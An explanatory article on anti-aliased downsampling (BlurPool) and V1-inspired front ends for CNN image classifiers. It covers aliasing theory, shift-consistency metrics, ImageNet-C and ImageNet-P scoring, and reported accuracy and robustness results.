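# Anti-aliased downsampling and V1-inspired front ends for image robustness

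## Shift invariance, aliasing and how robustness is measured

Image classification assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. The convolutional neural network (CNN), a stack of layers that learns image filters from labelled examples, became the standard tool for this task in the 2010s and is still widely used alongside newer vision transformers. Researchers usually train and compare such networks on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories. A network that scores well on ImageNet may still change its answer after a one-pixel shift, a blur or a little added noise, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

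Most methods for improving image robustness change the training data, but anti-aliased downsampling and V1-inspired front ends change the network itself. Anti-aliased downsampling, best known in the form of BlurPool, blurs feature maps before each reduction in resolution. V1-inspired front ends, of which VOneNet is the main example, replace the first layers with a fixed model of early visual processing in primates.

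V1 is the primary visual cortex. In primates, the retina sends signals down the optic nerve. Most of the nerve's fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a part of the thalamus that projects to V1. V1 feeds the later cortical areas that object recognition depends on.

### Filters and shifts

A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are grids of weights, often 3 by 3 pixels. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a grid called a feature map, where a high value marks a spot that resembles the filter's pattern. The network then applies a nonlinear function to each value separately, most commonly ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The next layer slides its own filters over the result.

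Since the same filter visits every position, an object that moves three pixels to the right should produce the same responses three pixels further right. This property is shift equivariance. If $\mathcal{F}$ stands for the layers of the network and $X$ for the image, then

$$\mathcal{F}(\mathrm{Shift}(X)) = \mathrm{Shift}(\mathcal{F}(X)).$$

Shift invariance is the stronger demand that the output stay exactly as it was:

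$$\mathcal{F}(\mathrm{Shift}(X)) = \mathcal{F}(X).$$

An image classifier should have equivariant internal features and an invariant output, because shifting a dog two pixels to the left doesn't change its label. Many CNNs make this transition with global average pooling, which replaces each final feature map with its mean. The mean doesn't depend on where in the map the high values lie. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) gives the argument as $g(f(\tau(x))) = g(\tau(f(x))) = g(f(x))$, where $\tau$ is a shift, $f$ is an equivariant feature extractor and $g$ is an invariant classifier.

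The argument for shift invariance fails at downsampling. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network that serves as the reference model in much of this literature, takes in an image 224 pixels wide and halves the width five times, to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. This saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the scene. A strided convolution halves a feature map by moving its filter two pixels at a time. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, and average-pooling keeps the mean. Each is equivalent to computing a full-resolution map and then discarding three of every four values.

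*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses a row of eight numbers to show that shifting an input can change the output of max-pooling. With a window of two and a stride of two, max-pooling turns [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1] into [0,1,0,1]. When the row shifts by one position, the same operation returns [1,1,1,1].

### The sampling theorem

In signal processing, the sampling theorem guarantees that regularly spaced samples determine a signal completely if there are more than two of them for every cycle of its finest detail. When the samples are sparser than that, the fine detail reappears as false coarse detail, an effect called aliasing. Aliasing can make wagon wheels seem to turn backwards in films, for example.

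If an image has alternating black and white columns, keeping every second column can produce a solid black image. Shifting the original by one column first would make the result solid white.

The size of the error has an exact expression. Let $X(\omega)$ be the amount of frequency $\omega$ in a one-dimensional signal, with $\omega = 0$ for the overall level and $\omega = \pi$ for the fastest possible alternation. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, write the spectrum of the even-numbered samples as

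$$Y_0(\omega) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[X(\omega/2) + X(\omega/2 + \pi)\right],$$

where the second term is the aliased part. Global average pooling reads off only the value at $\omega = 0$. For the even samples that value is $\tfrac12[X(0)+X(\pi)]$, and for the odd samples, which a one-pixel shift puts in their place, it is $\tfrac12[X(0)-X(\pi)]$. The two averages differ by exactly $X(\pi)$, so a one-pixel shift alters the final average by as much of the finest detail as the map contained.

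If the input to a halving step moves by two pixels, its output moves by one and otherwise stays the same. The next halving is guaranteed to behave the same way only if that output moves by an even number of pixels, so the original input must move by a multiple of four. Each further halving doubles the requirement, and after five of them the guarantee covers only shifts that are multiples of $2^5 = 32$ pixels. This is true of only one of the 1,024 ways to offset an image within a 32-by-32 block. The other offsets may also do no harm, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

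Zhang calls this periodic-N shift equivariance and measured it in a VGG network, an older CNN design with five max-pooling steps, trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. He compared the network's feature maps for every possible offset of the input. Equivariance was perfect up to the first subsampling step. After that, it held only on a regular grid of offsets whose spacing doubled with each later step.

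### What a one-pixel shift does to a trained network

A network whose architecture doesn't guarantee shift invariance might still learn it in training. ImageNet training normally uses random crops of each photograph, so the network sees the same object at many positions. Azulay and Weiss (2018; journal version 2019) tested whether this is enough in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*

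They tested six pretrained CNNs, three from Keras and three from PyTorch, on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images. Each test compared two versions of an image that differed by one pixel in position or size. In the crop protocol, they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to 224 by 224, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In the embedding protocol, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel. A second version of this protocol filled the background with colours extended from the photograph, and a third kept the photograph in place but enlarged it by one pixel. They recorded how often the top predicted class changed, and also the average change in that class's probability, to rule out that the flips were merely swaps between two nearly tied classes.

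| Network and package | Top class changes, crop | Top class changes, small image on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% |

Later papers tend to repeat the 30% figure, often without describing the protocol, which used small images on an unfamiliar background. On crops like those used in training, the rate is 5% to 14%, which is still high for a change nobody can see. The two ResNet-50s also differ from each other more than the three PyTorch architectures do, so results from one pretrained copy of a network are limited evidence about its design.

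Azulay and Weiss trace the failures to subsampling that ignores the sampling theorem. They trained separate classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones. In the Keras version of InceptionResNetV2, the total subsampling factor is 60, so exact invariance can be expected for only one translation in 3,600. Their clearest evidence comes from two small AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant, even at image sizes it had not been trained on. However, removing subsampling takes too much computation for large images.

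Azulay and Weiss argue that training on random crops does not make a network shift invariant in general, because it learns invariance only for images that resemble its training images. ImageNet photographers frame their subjects in predictable ways. For example, nearly all the Tibetan terrier images are centred close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss scored each test image by its similarity to its ten nearest training images. Under the crop protocol, sensitivity to a one-pixel shift was close to zero for the most typical images and close to 30% for the least typical. This result is a correlation. Unusual images also tend to get less confident predictions, and a prediction near the border between two classes flips easily whatever the cause. Azulay and Weiss checked confidence separately and found that it also predicted invariance, though apparently less well than similarity did.

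They also doubted that blurring each map before subsampling would solve the problem. Blurring would be enough in a purely linear network, but ReLU cuts off values at a threshold, which creates new fine detail after the blur has removed the old. In their small example, a single spike and a copy shifted by one pixel become (0,4,4,0) and (1,6,1,0) after blurring and subsampling. Both sum to 8, but a threshold of 5 removes the first signal entirely and leaves one active position in the second. Networks with such a blur still changed their answer about 15% of the time when the embedded picture had an unfamiliar size.

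The networks discussed above all date from before 2019, but *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) still cites single-pixel failures as a weakness of current models.

### Consistency and the kinds of shift

The usual measure of stability under shifts is consistency, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under a random shift. Zhang draws two random shifts of each image and compares the two predictions:

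$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max P(\mathrm{Shift}_1(X)) = \arg\max P(\mathrm{Shift}_2(X))\}\right].$$

Other papers compare the network's predictions for the original image and one shifted copy. Either way, the score doesn't depend on the correct label, so a network that gave every image the same label would score 100%. Consistency therefore needs to be reported together with accuracy.

Consistency also depends on the range of shifts tested. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) measured a ResNet-50 at 94.5% consistency for one-pixel shifts and 91.6% for nine-pixel shifts. They also report a worst-case score, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under every allowed shift, which for the same network is 86.5% with one-pixel shifts. The paper's headline claim is that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images in state-of-the-art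 models such as DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a very large image collection. This figure comes from a stricter test, which takes the worst shift for each image and checks whether the representation still retrieves the same nearest neighbour from some 1,300 pictures of the same category. By contrast, DINOv2's predicted class stays the same under a random one-pixel shift 97.6% of the time.

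The meaning of "shift" also varies between papers. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. No information is lost, so if the convolutions also wrap round, any failure must come from the network's own operations. Cyclic shifts therefore suit proofs and controlled tests, although cameras don't produce them. A crop shift moves a window across a larger picture, so some pixels leave the frame and new ones enter. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that these small border differences grow and spread from layer to layer, until invariance fails even without downsampling. Their ResNet-18, with a sampling rule designed for exact invariance, scored 100% on CIFAR-10 under cyclic shifts and 95.12% under crop shifts with ordinary zero padding. An unmodified ResNet-18 scored about 90.8% in both settings.

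A fractional shift moves the image by part of a pixel. Michaeli and colleagues define it by treating the pixels $x[n]$ as samples, spaced $T$ apart, of the one smooth signal $z(t)$ that the sampling theorem allows, and reading that signal at displaced points, so that $\tau_\Delta x[n] = z(nT + \Delta)$. Most shifts in practice are fractional, since a moving camera rarely displaces the scene by a whole number of pixels. Testing with them also reveals which designs handle only whole-pixel shifts. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested XCiT-Nano, a small vision transformer, under cyclic shifts and found 83.7% consistency for whole-pixel shifts and 82.0% for half-pixel ones. A version with adaptive sampling reached 100% for whole-pixel shifts but 87.5% for half-pixel ones. Claims of perfect consistency therefore usually apply only to whole-pixel cyclic shifts.

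### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the benchmarks commonly used for image damage other than shifts. Its ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Networks should not be trained on these corruptions before testing, and the benchmark supplies four others for tuning.

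Corruption benchmarks degrade images with fixed procedures that don't depend on the network, so they measure average performance on degraded images. A white-box attack uses the network's gradients to search for the small change most likely to cause an error, so it measures worst-case performance.

Some corruptions are harder than others, and the benchmark corrects for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. With $E_{s,c}$ for a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

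$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better. The relative version subtracts each network's error on clean images, and so measures how far performance falls:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{\mathrm{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}})}.$$

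Under Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 88.6%. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80, so its average error is about 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9%. The clean errors are 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is therefore (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0 / 45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on noisy images than AlexNet, but noise increases its error slightly more.

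Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better overall accuracy. Relative mCE can make a network that is poor on clean images look robust, because its accuracy has little room to fall. Most papers report mCE, which is an average, so a gain on noise can hide a loss on blur.

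ImageNet-P tests stability with sequences of more than 30 frames, each made from one validation image by ten kinds of slight perturbation. In most sequences every frame changes the previous one a little further; in the translation sequences the picture slides one pixel per frame. Write $y_{k,t}$ for the class that the network predicts on frame $t$ of sequence $k$. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is

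$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{t \geq 2}\,[\,y_{k,t} \neq y_{k,t-1}\,]}{m\,(n-1)},$$

where the square bracket counts 1 if the two classes differ and 0 if they agree. The result is the share of steps at which the top class changes. For the noise sequences, where frames have no natural order, the comparison is with the clean first frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and the average over the ten perturbations is the mean flip rate (mFR). ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, flips at 15.6% of steps when the image changes scale, against 23.53% for AlexNet, which makes a flip rate of 66.

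The translation sequences offer a check on the one-pixel results. AlexNet's prediction flips at 11.01% of steps, and ResNet-50's flip rate is 44% of AlexNet's, so ResNet-50 changes its prediction at about 4.8% of one-pixel steps. Azulay and Weiss found 6.1% for the PyTorch version under their crop protocol, and the consistency that Shifman and Weiss measured implies 5.5%. So about one in twenty is a fair estimate for this network on ordinary photographs.

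### Converting between scores

Papers report ImageNet-C results as mCE, raw error averaged over corruptions, accuracy (100 minus the raw error) or relative gain, and these measures are easy to confuse. For a standard ResNet-50, Zhang reports an mCE of 76.4 and a raw error of 60.6%, which is equivalent to an accuracy of 39.4%.

Suppose a change to a network lowers its raw error from 60% to 57%, raising its accuracy by 3 percentage points, from 40% to 43%. A paper could correctly report this as either a 7.5% relative gain in accuracy (3/40) or a 5% relative cut in error (3/60). The mCE would fall by roughly 3/0.789 = 3.8 points, because it is measured relative to AlexNet's raw error, which averages 78.9% over the 15 corruptions.

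The last conversion is only approximate, because mCE is a mean of ratios. ResNet-50 has corruption errors of 80 on Gaussian noise and 57 on brightness, which average 68.5, but dividing its summed raw errors on the two corruptions by AlexNet's sum gives about 71. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which reports both the raw average and mCE, warns that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, so the images themselves can also cause small discrepancies. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two papers may come only from these differences, and the safest comparisons are between networks that one team trained and tested together.

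## BlurPool: a fixed blur before each downsampling step

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Early CNNs did something similar by downsampling with average-pooling, which blurs mildly. Max-pooling then became the usual choice because researchers found that it gave better accuracy, while newer networks such as ResNet relied mostly on strided convolutions. Neither operation blurs the feature map before discarding values. Most researchers came to treat blurring and max-pooling as competing ways to shrink a feature map, and simply inserting a blur into a deep network tended to lower its accuracy.

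Zhang argued that anti-aliasing is compatible with standard downsampling operations. His method, BlurPool, keeps a network's existing downsampling operation and adds a fixed blur just before the step that discards values.

### Splitting the downsampling step in two

Max-pooling does two jobs at once. It finds the largest value in each window, and it keeps only some of the windows. Let $\mathrm{Max}_k$ take the maximum over a window of width $k$ at every position, and let $\mathrm{Subsample}_s$ keep every $s$-th value. Then

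$$\mathrm{MaxPool}_{k,s} = \mathrm{Subsample}_s \circ \mathrm{Max}_k,$$

where the operation on the right of the circle comes first. The dense maximum is shift equivariant, because it treats every position alike. Only the subsampling breaks equivariance, so Zhang puts a blur with an $m \times m$ filter between the two:

$$\mathrm{MaxPool}_{k,s} \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Subsample}_s \circ \mathrm{Blur}_m \circ \mathrm{Max}_k = \mathrm{BlurPool}_{m,s} \circ \mathrm{Max}_k.$$

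BlurPool means the blur and the subsampling together. In practice, a program does both in one pass to avoid computing blurred values that it would then discard.

A strided convolution splits in the same way. The network runs the convolution at every position, applies ReLU, and then blurs and subsamples:

$$\mathrm{ReLU} \circ \mathrm{Conv}_{k,s} \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{BlurPool}_{m,s} \circ \mathrm{ReLU} \circ \mathrm{Conv}_{k,1}.$$

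The blur has to follow the ReLU because ReLU creates new fine detail, which an earlier blur would miss. Average-pooling is already a blur followed by subsampling, so the only change there is a better filter:

$$\mathrm{AvgPool}_{k,s} \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{BlurPool}_{m,s}.$$

Zhang illustrates the effect on max-pooling with the row [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1]. The calculation below uses a window of two and lets the ends of the row wrap round. It blurs with the Tri-3 filter, [1,2,1] divided by 4, which replaces each value with half of that value plus a quarter of each neighbour.

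| Step | Values at positions 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Signal | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Dense maximum | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Dense maximum after the Tri-3 blur | .5, .75, 1, .75, .5, .75, 1, .75 |

At position 1, for example, the dense maximum is 0 and both neighbours are 1, so the blurred value is (1 + 0 + 1)/4 = .5. Ordinary max-pooling subsamples the second row of the table, keeping positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, which gives [0,1,0,1]. If the signal moves by one pixel, it keeps the other four positions and gives [1,1,1,1]. BlurPool subsamples the third row and gives [.5,1,.5,1] before the shift and [.75,.75,.75,.75] after it.

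The two blurred results still differ, as they should. When the input moves by one pixel, a map at half the resolution should move by half a pixel, and the value halfway between .5 and 1 is .75. Both results average .75, whereas the averages without the blur are .5 and 1. With the blur, a network that ended with global average pooling here would give the same output for both positions of the signal.

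This follows from the formula for aliasing, in which the averages of the even and odd samples differ by $X(\pi)$. Tri-3 removes the frequency $\pi$. On a row that alternates between 1 and −1, it returns (−1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0 at each 1, and also 0 at each −1. The equality holds exactly for one halving with no nonlinearity after it. A real network has several halvings with ReLUs between them, and Azulay and Weiss's example of a threshold that undoes the benefit of a blur applies fully to BlurPool.

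### The three filters

Zhang tested three main filters. Rect-2 has the weights [1,1] and is a plain moving average. Tri-3, with weights [1,2,1], is Rect-2 applied twice. Bin-5, with weights [1,4,6,4,1], is Rect-2 applied four times and is the standard filter in Laplacian pyramids, which store an image at several resolutions. He makes each filter two-dimensional by multiplying the weights written as a column by the same weights written as a row, then dividing by the total. Tri-3 becomes a 3-by-3 grid with 4/16 in the centre, 2/16 at the sides and 1/16 in the corners.

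Applying Rect-2 twice gives Tri-3, and applying it four times gives Bin-5. Rect-2 multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\cos(\omega/2)$, so Tri-3 multiplies it by $\cos^2(\omega/2)$ and Bin-5 by $\cos^4(\omega/2)$. Once the resolution is halved, the grid can represent only frequencies below $\pi/2$, so an ideal filter would keep all frequencies below that limit and remove all those above it.

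| Filter | Weights | Share kept at $\pi/4$, which the coarser grid can hold | Share kept at $3\pi/4$, which would alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rect-2 | [1,1] | 92% | 38% |
| Tri-3 | [1,2,1] | 85% | 15% |
| Bin-5 | [1,4,6,4,1] | 73% | 2% |

Bin-5 removes nearly all of the detail that would alias at $3\pi/4$, but it also weakens detail that the next layer could have used. Later designs changed the filter. For example, *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses a learned filter that adapts to the content. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) cuts off high frequencies directly, motivated by the objection that BlurPool is not strictly shift equivariant.

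### Accuracy and consistency on ImageNet

Zhang trained anti-aliased versions of nine networks with PyTorch's standard training schedules and compared them with the off-the-shelf PyTorch models. He measured consistency between two randomly shifted crops of each validation photograph. The results for ResNet-50 and the twice-as-deep ResNet-101 were as follows.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
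| ResNet-50 | 76.16% | 89.20% |
| ResNet-50 with Rect-2 | 76.81% | 89.96% |
| ResNet-50 with Tri-3 | 76.83% | 90.91% |
| ResNet-50 with Bin-5 | 77.04% | 91.31% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 89.81% |
| ResNet-101 with Bin-5 | 77.92% | 91.74% |

ResNet-50's consistency rises by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points with the three filters, from weakest to strongest, and its clean accuracy rises by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Switching to ResNet-101, which is twice as deep, adds 1.2 points of accuracy but only 0.6 points of consistency. Bin-5 therefore gives ResNet-50 almost three quarters of the accuracy gain and more than three times the consistency gain of the deeper network, without adding trainable weights. ResNet-101 also improves with the blur.

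The original ResNet-50 classifies the two crops differently for 10.8% of images. With Bin-5 the rate is still 8.7%, so the blur removes only about a fifth of the inconsistent predictions.

The gain in clean accuracy surprised Zhang, since a blur discards information. His explanation is that the blur acts as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting accidental features of its training images. As partial support, he found that when he trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the blur, its learned filters were smoother throughout the network, meaning that their weights varied less from pixel to pixel. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, and he left the reason generalisation improves to future work.

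All three filters improved both accuracy and consistency in all nine networks, which also included AlexNet, two versions of VGG16, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, a small network for phones. AlexNet's consistency rose the most, from 78.2% to 82.5% with Bin-5, but its accuracy rose by only 0.03 points.

Among the ResNets, the accuracy gain shrinks with depth. Bin-5 adds 1.64 points to ResNet-18, 0.90 to ResNet-34, 0.88 to ResNet-50 and 0.55 to ResNet-101. The consistency gain falls from 3.14 points in ResNet-18 to 1.93 in ResNet-34 and then stays near 2. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern would be consistent with deeper networks learning some of what the blur provides.

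Zhang trained the anti-aliased networks himself but used pretrained baselines, which weakens the comparison. Small differences between the training runs could explain some of a 0.7-point gain, and he reports only one figure per network, with no range over repeated runs. Those differences are unlikely to explain all of the gain, because all 27 comparisons showed an improvement and the gains in consistency were larger.

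### Corruptions and perturbations

Zhang also tested the ResNet-50 variants on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. He designed the blur to make networks less sensitive to shifts, and none of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C is a shift, so ImageNet-C was a test of whether the blur also helps with other kinds of image damage.

| ResNet-50 | mCE | Raw error on ImageNet-C | mFR | Raw flip rate on ImageNet-P |
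|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.4 | 60.6% | 58.0 | 7.92% |
| Rect-2 | 75.2 | 59.5% | 56.3 | 7.71% |
| Tri-3 | 73.7 | 58.4% | 51.9 | 7.05% |
| Bin-5 | 73.4 | 58.1% | 51.2 | 6.90% |

All four measures improve with each stronger filter. For ImageNet-P, most of the improvement comes between Rect-2 and Tri-3. Bin-5 cuts the prediction flip rate by 22% for translation, from 4.86% to 3.78% of one-pixel steps. It also cuts the rate by 17% for rotation, 17% for changes of scale and about 12% for noise. The flip rate rises for only one of the ten perturbations, brightness, from 3.03% to 3.15%.

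Part of the fall in mCE may reflect better accuracy on clean images. Bin-5 lowers the raw error by 2.4 points on ImageNet-C and by 0.9 points on clean images. If the clean gain carried over one for one, it would explain a little over a third of the ImageNet-C improvement. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy shrinks from 36.7 points for the original ResNet-50 to 35.2 points with Bin-5.

Relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error from its corruption errors before comparing it with AlexNet. Calculated from Zhang's errors on each corruption and the AlexNet errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich list, it is 104.6 for the original network, close to their own 105.0, and 100.4 for the version with Bin-5. Corruption therefore reduces the anti-aliased network's accuracy slightly less than the original's, and about as much as AlexNet's.

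The assumption that clean gains carry over one for one may itself be too generous to the blur. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a stricter standard. They fit a curve $\beta$ through ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the altered test set from accuracy on the standard one, and define the effective robustness of a network $f$ as

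$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the standard accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ the accuracy on the altered set. A network gets credit only for being above the curve.

Comparing two ResNets gives a crude estimate of how much of BlurPool's gain in corruption robustness comes from its higher clean accuracy. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, ResNet-18 has a clean error of 30.2% and an mCE of 84.7, and ResNet-50 has 23.9% and 76.7, so mCE falls by about 1.3 points for each point of clean error. At that rate, the 0.9-point gain in clean accuracy from Bin-5 would lower mCE by 1.1 points. The actual fall was 3.0, which leaves almost two points that accuracy doesn't explain. This estimate depends on which networks are compared. Between a batch-normalised VGG-19 (25.8% and 81.6) and ResNet-50, the slope is twice as steep, which would leave less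 than one point. The blur probably does give some corruption robustness beyond its effect on accuracy, but the size of that extra gain is uncertain.

### Which corruptions improve

The average also hides large differences between corruptions. The next table gives Zhang's raw errors for ResNet-50, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Original | Bin-5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
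| Gaussian noise | 68.7% | 64.3% | −4.4 |
| Shot noise | 71.1% | 66.4% | −4.7 |
| Impulse noise | 74.0% | 69.9% | −4.2 |
| Defocus blur | 61.4% | 60.3% | −1.1 |
| Frosted glass blur | 73.4% | 71.4% | −2.0 |
| Motion blur | 61.4% | 61.6% | +0.2 |
| Zoom blur | 63.9% | 61.3% | −2.7 |
| Snow | 67.8% | 66.8% | −0.9 |
| Frost | 62.1% | 59.8% | −2.3 |
| Fog | 54.6% | 51.8% | −2.8 |
| Brightness | 32.0% | 31.5% | −0.5 |
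| Contrast | 61.3% | 58.1% | −3.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 55.2% | 55.3% | +0.1 |
| Pixelation | 55.2% | 50.8% | −4.4 |
| JPEG compression | 46.3% | 42.8% | −3.5 |

Results improve on 13 of the 15 corruptions. The three kinds of noise, pixelation and JPEG compression account for 58% of the total improvement, and all five add false detail at the scale of a few pixels. The effect of the blur is clearest for noise. Bin-5 replaces each value with a weighted average over a 5-by-5 patch, which would leave only 27% of the noise's standard deviation if the noise at neighbouring positions were independent. The real reduction is smaller because earlier convolutions have already mixed the noise across positions.

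This mechanism should help least with blur corruptions, since they remove detail. Their errors still fall by 1.4 points on average, which Zhang found surprising, but that is only about half a point more than the gain on clean images. Snow and defocus blur improve by about as much as clean accuracy does, and motion blur and elastic distortion don't improve at all. The table gives no reason to expect a benefit beyond ordinary accuracy for a camera whose main problem is movement.

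Tri-3 has a lower error than the stronger filter, Bin-5, on all three kinds of noise and on defocus blur (58.4% against 60.3%), but Bin-5 compensates with lower errors on fog and pixelation. The published errors of Rect-2 and Tri-3 are identical to two decimal places on both pixelation and JPEG compression, which may be a copying mistake.

Compared with other methods from the same period, BlurPool's 3.0-point reduction in mCE is about what a modest change of architecture gives and much less than a suitable change of training data gives. Hendrycks and Dietterich lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5 by evening out the local contrast of its input images and fine-tuning it for five epochs. DenseNet-121, whose layers each receive the outputs of many earlier layers, reached 73.4 without any special treatment, even though it was less accurate on clean images. ResNeXt-50, a modified ResNet-50,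 reached 68.2. Training a ResNet-50 on a mix of ordinary and artificially stylised photographs lowered its mCE to 69.3. BlurPool compares better on ImageNet-P, where the ResNet-50 with Bin-5 has an mFR of 51.2 and ResNeXt-50 has 52.4.

All of these corruptions are synthetic, and gains on them may not carry over to natural differences between photographs. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, and counted Zhang's anti-aliased AlexNet and DenseNet-121 among those designed or trained for robustness. Their test sets included ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's procedure, and neighbouring video frames. As a group, the robustness measures gave little or no improvement on these natural changes after accounting for clean accuracy. The exceptions they identify are networks trained on far more data and, for video frames, networks trained against adversarial attacks.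 Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so a lower mCE is weak evidence of better accuracy on new photographs.

### How much can training data supply instead?

The ImageNet networks were trained on random crops, so their consistency partly reflects shift tolerance learned from data. To separate this from the effect of the blur, Zhang trained a 13-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without random shifts of the training images. The shifts were cyclic, and the convolutions wrapped around the image edges. He also tried a longer filter, Bin-7, with weights [1,6,15,20,15,6,1].

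| Filter | Consistency, no shifts in training | Consistency, shifts in training | Accuracy on shifted images, no shifts in training | Accuracy on shifted images, shifts in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 96.6% | 87.4% | 93.8% |
| Rect-2 | 90.5% | 97.6% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Tri-3 | 93.9% | 98.0% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| Bin-5 | 96.3% | 98.4% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Bin-7 | 98.1% | 98.8% | 93.0% | 93.2% |

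Bin-5 raises consistency by 8.2 points (from 88.1% to 96.3%) without shifted training images, and by 1.8 points (from 96.6% to 98.4%) with them. Bin-5 and training on shifted images are about equally effective alone, each reducing inconsistent predictions from 11.9% to between 3% and 4%. Their effects overlap largely but not completely, since using both reduces inconsistent predictions to 1.6%.

When the training data already contains shifts, the plain network is the most accurate on shifted images, at 93.8%, and Bin-5 scores 0.6 points lower. Without shifted training images, Bin-5 adds 5.2 points. The blur works as a substitute for data, so it helps most when the training set doesn't cover the positions that the network will meet. The loss in accuracy may be specific to VGG, however. With Bin-5, a DenseNet with two average-pooling layers went from 97.7% to 98.8% consistency even when it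 trained on shifted images, and its accuracy rose from 94.4% to 94.5%.

Zhang also tested the VGG network against an adversary that chose the worst shift for each image. At the largest setting, an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at all 1,024 possible positions. The network with a Bin-7 filter, trained without shifts, did better on this test than the plain network trained with them. Random crops during training cover only a sample of positions for each image, whereas the blur applies to all of them. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) later put a dense maximum and a Bin-5 filter into three-layer networks and compared their outputs for images shifted by up to 10 pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the anti-aliased networks were more translation invariant with or without subsampling.

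Zhang compared his design with some alternatives in the same CIFAR-10 set-up, using VGG trained on shifted images. Putting the blur before the maximum instead of after it lowered Bin-7's accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6% and its consistency from 98.8% to 98.6%. A layer that mixes max-pooling and average-pooling in learned proportions reached 97.2% consistency, against 97.6% for a dense maximum followed by Rect-2. Letting training adjust the blur weights lowered the five-weight filter's consistency from 98.4% to 97.3%, since the training objective doesn't reward consistency directly.

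### Costs and limits

BlurPool adds little computation to a network that downsamples by max-pooling. Zhang timed the 13-layer VGG on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, where a forward pass on 100 CIFAR images took 10.19 milliseconds. Taking the maximum at every position added 3.0%, and the blur added a further 5.5% to 9.3%, depending on filter length. Averaging the network's predictions over every possible shift would multiply the computation by 1,024.

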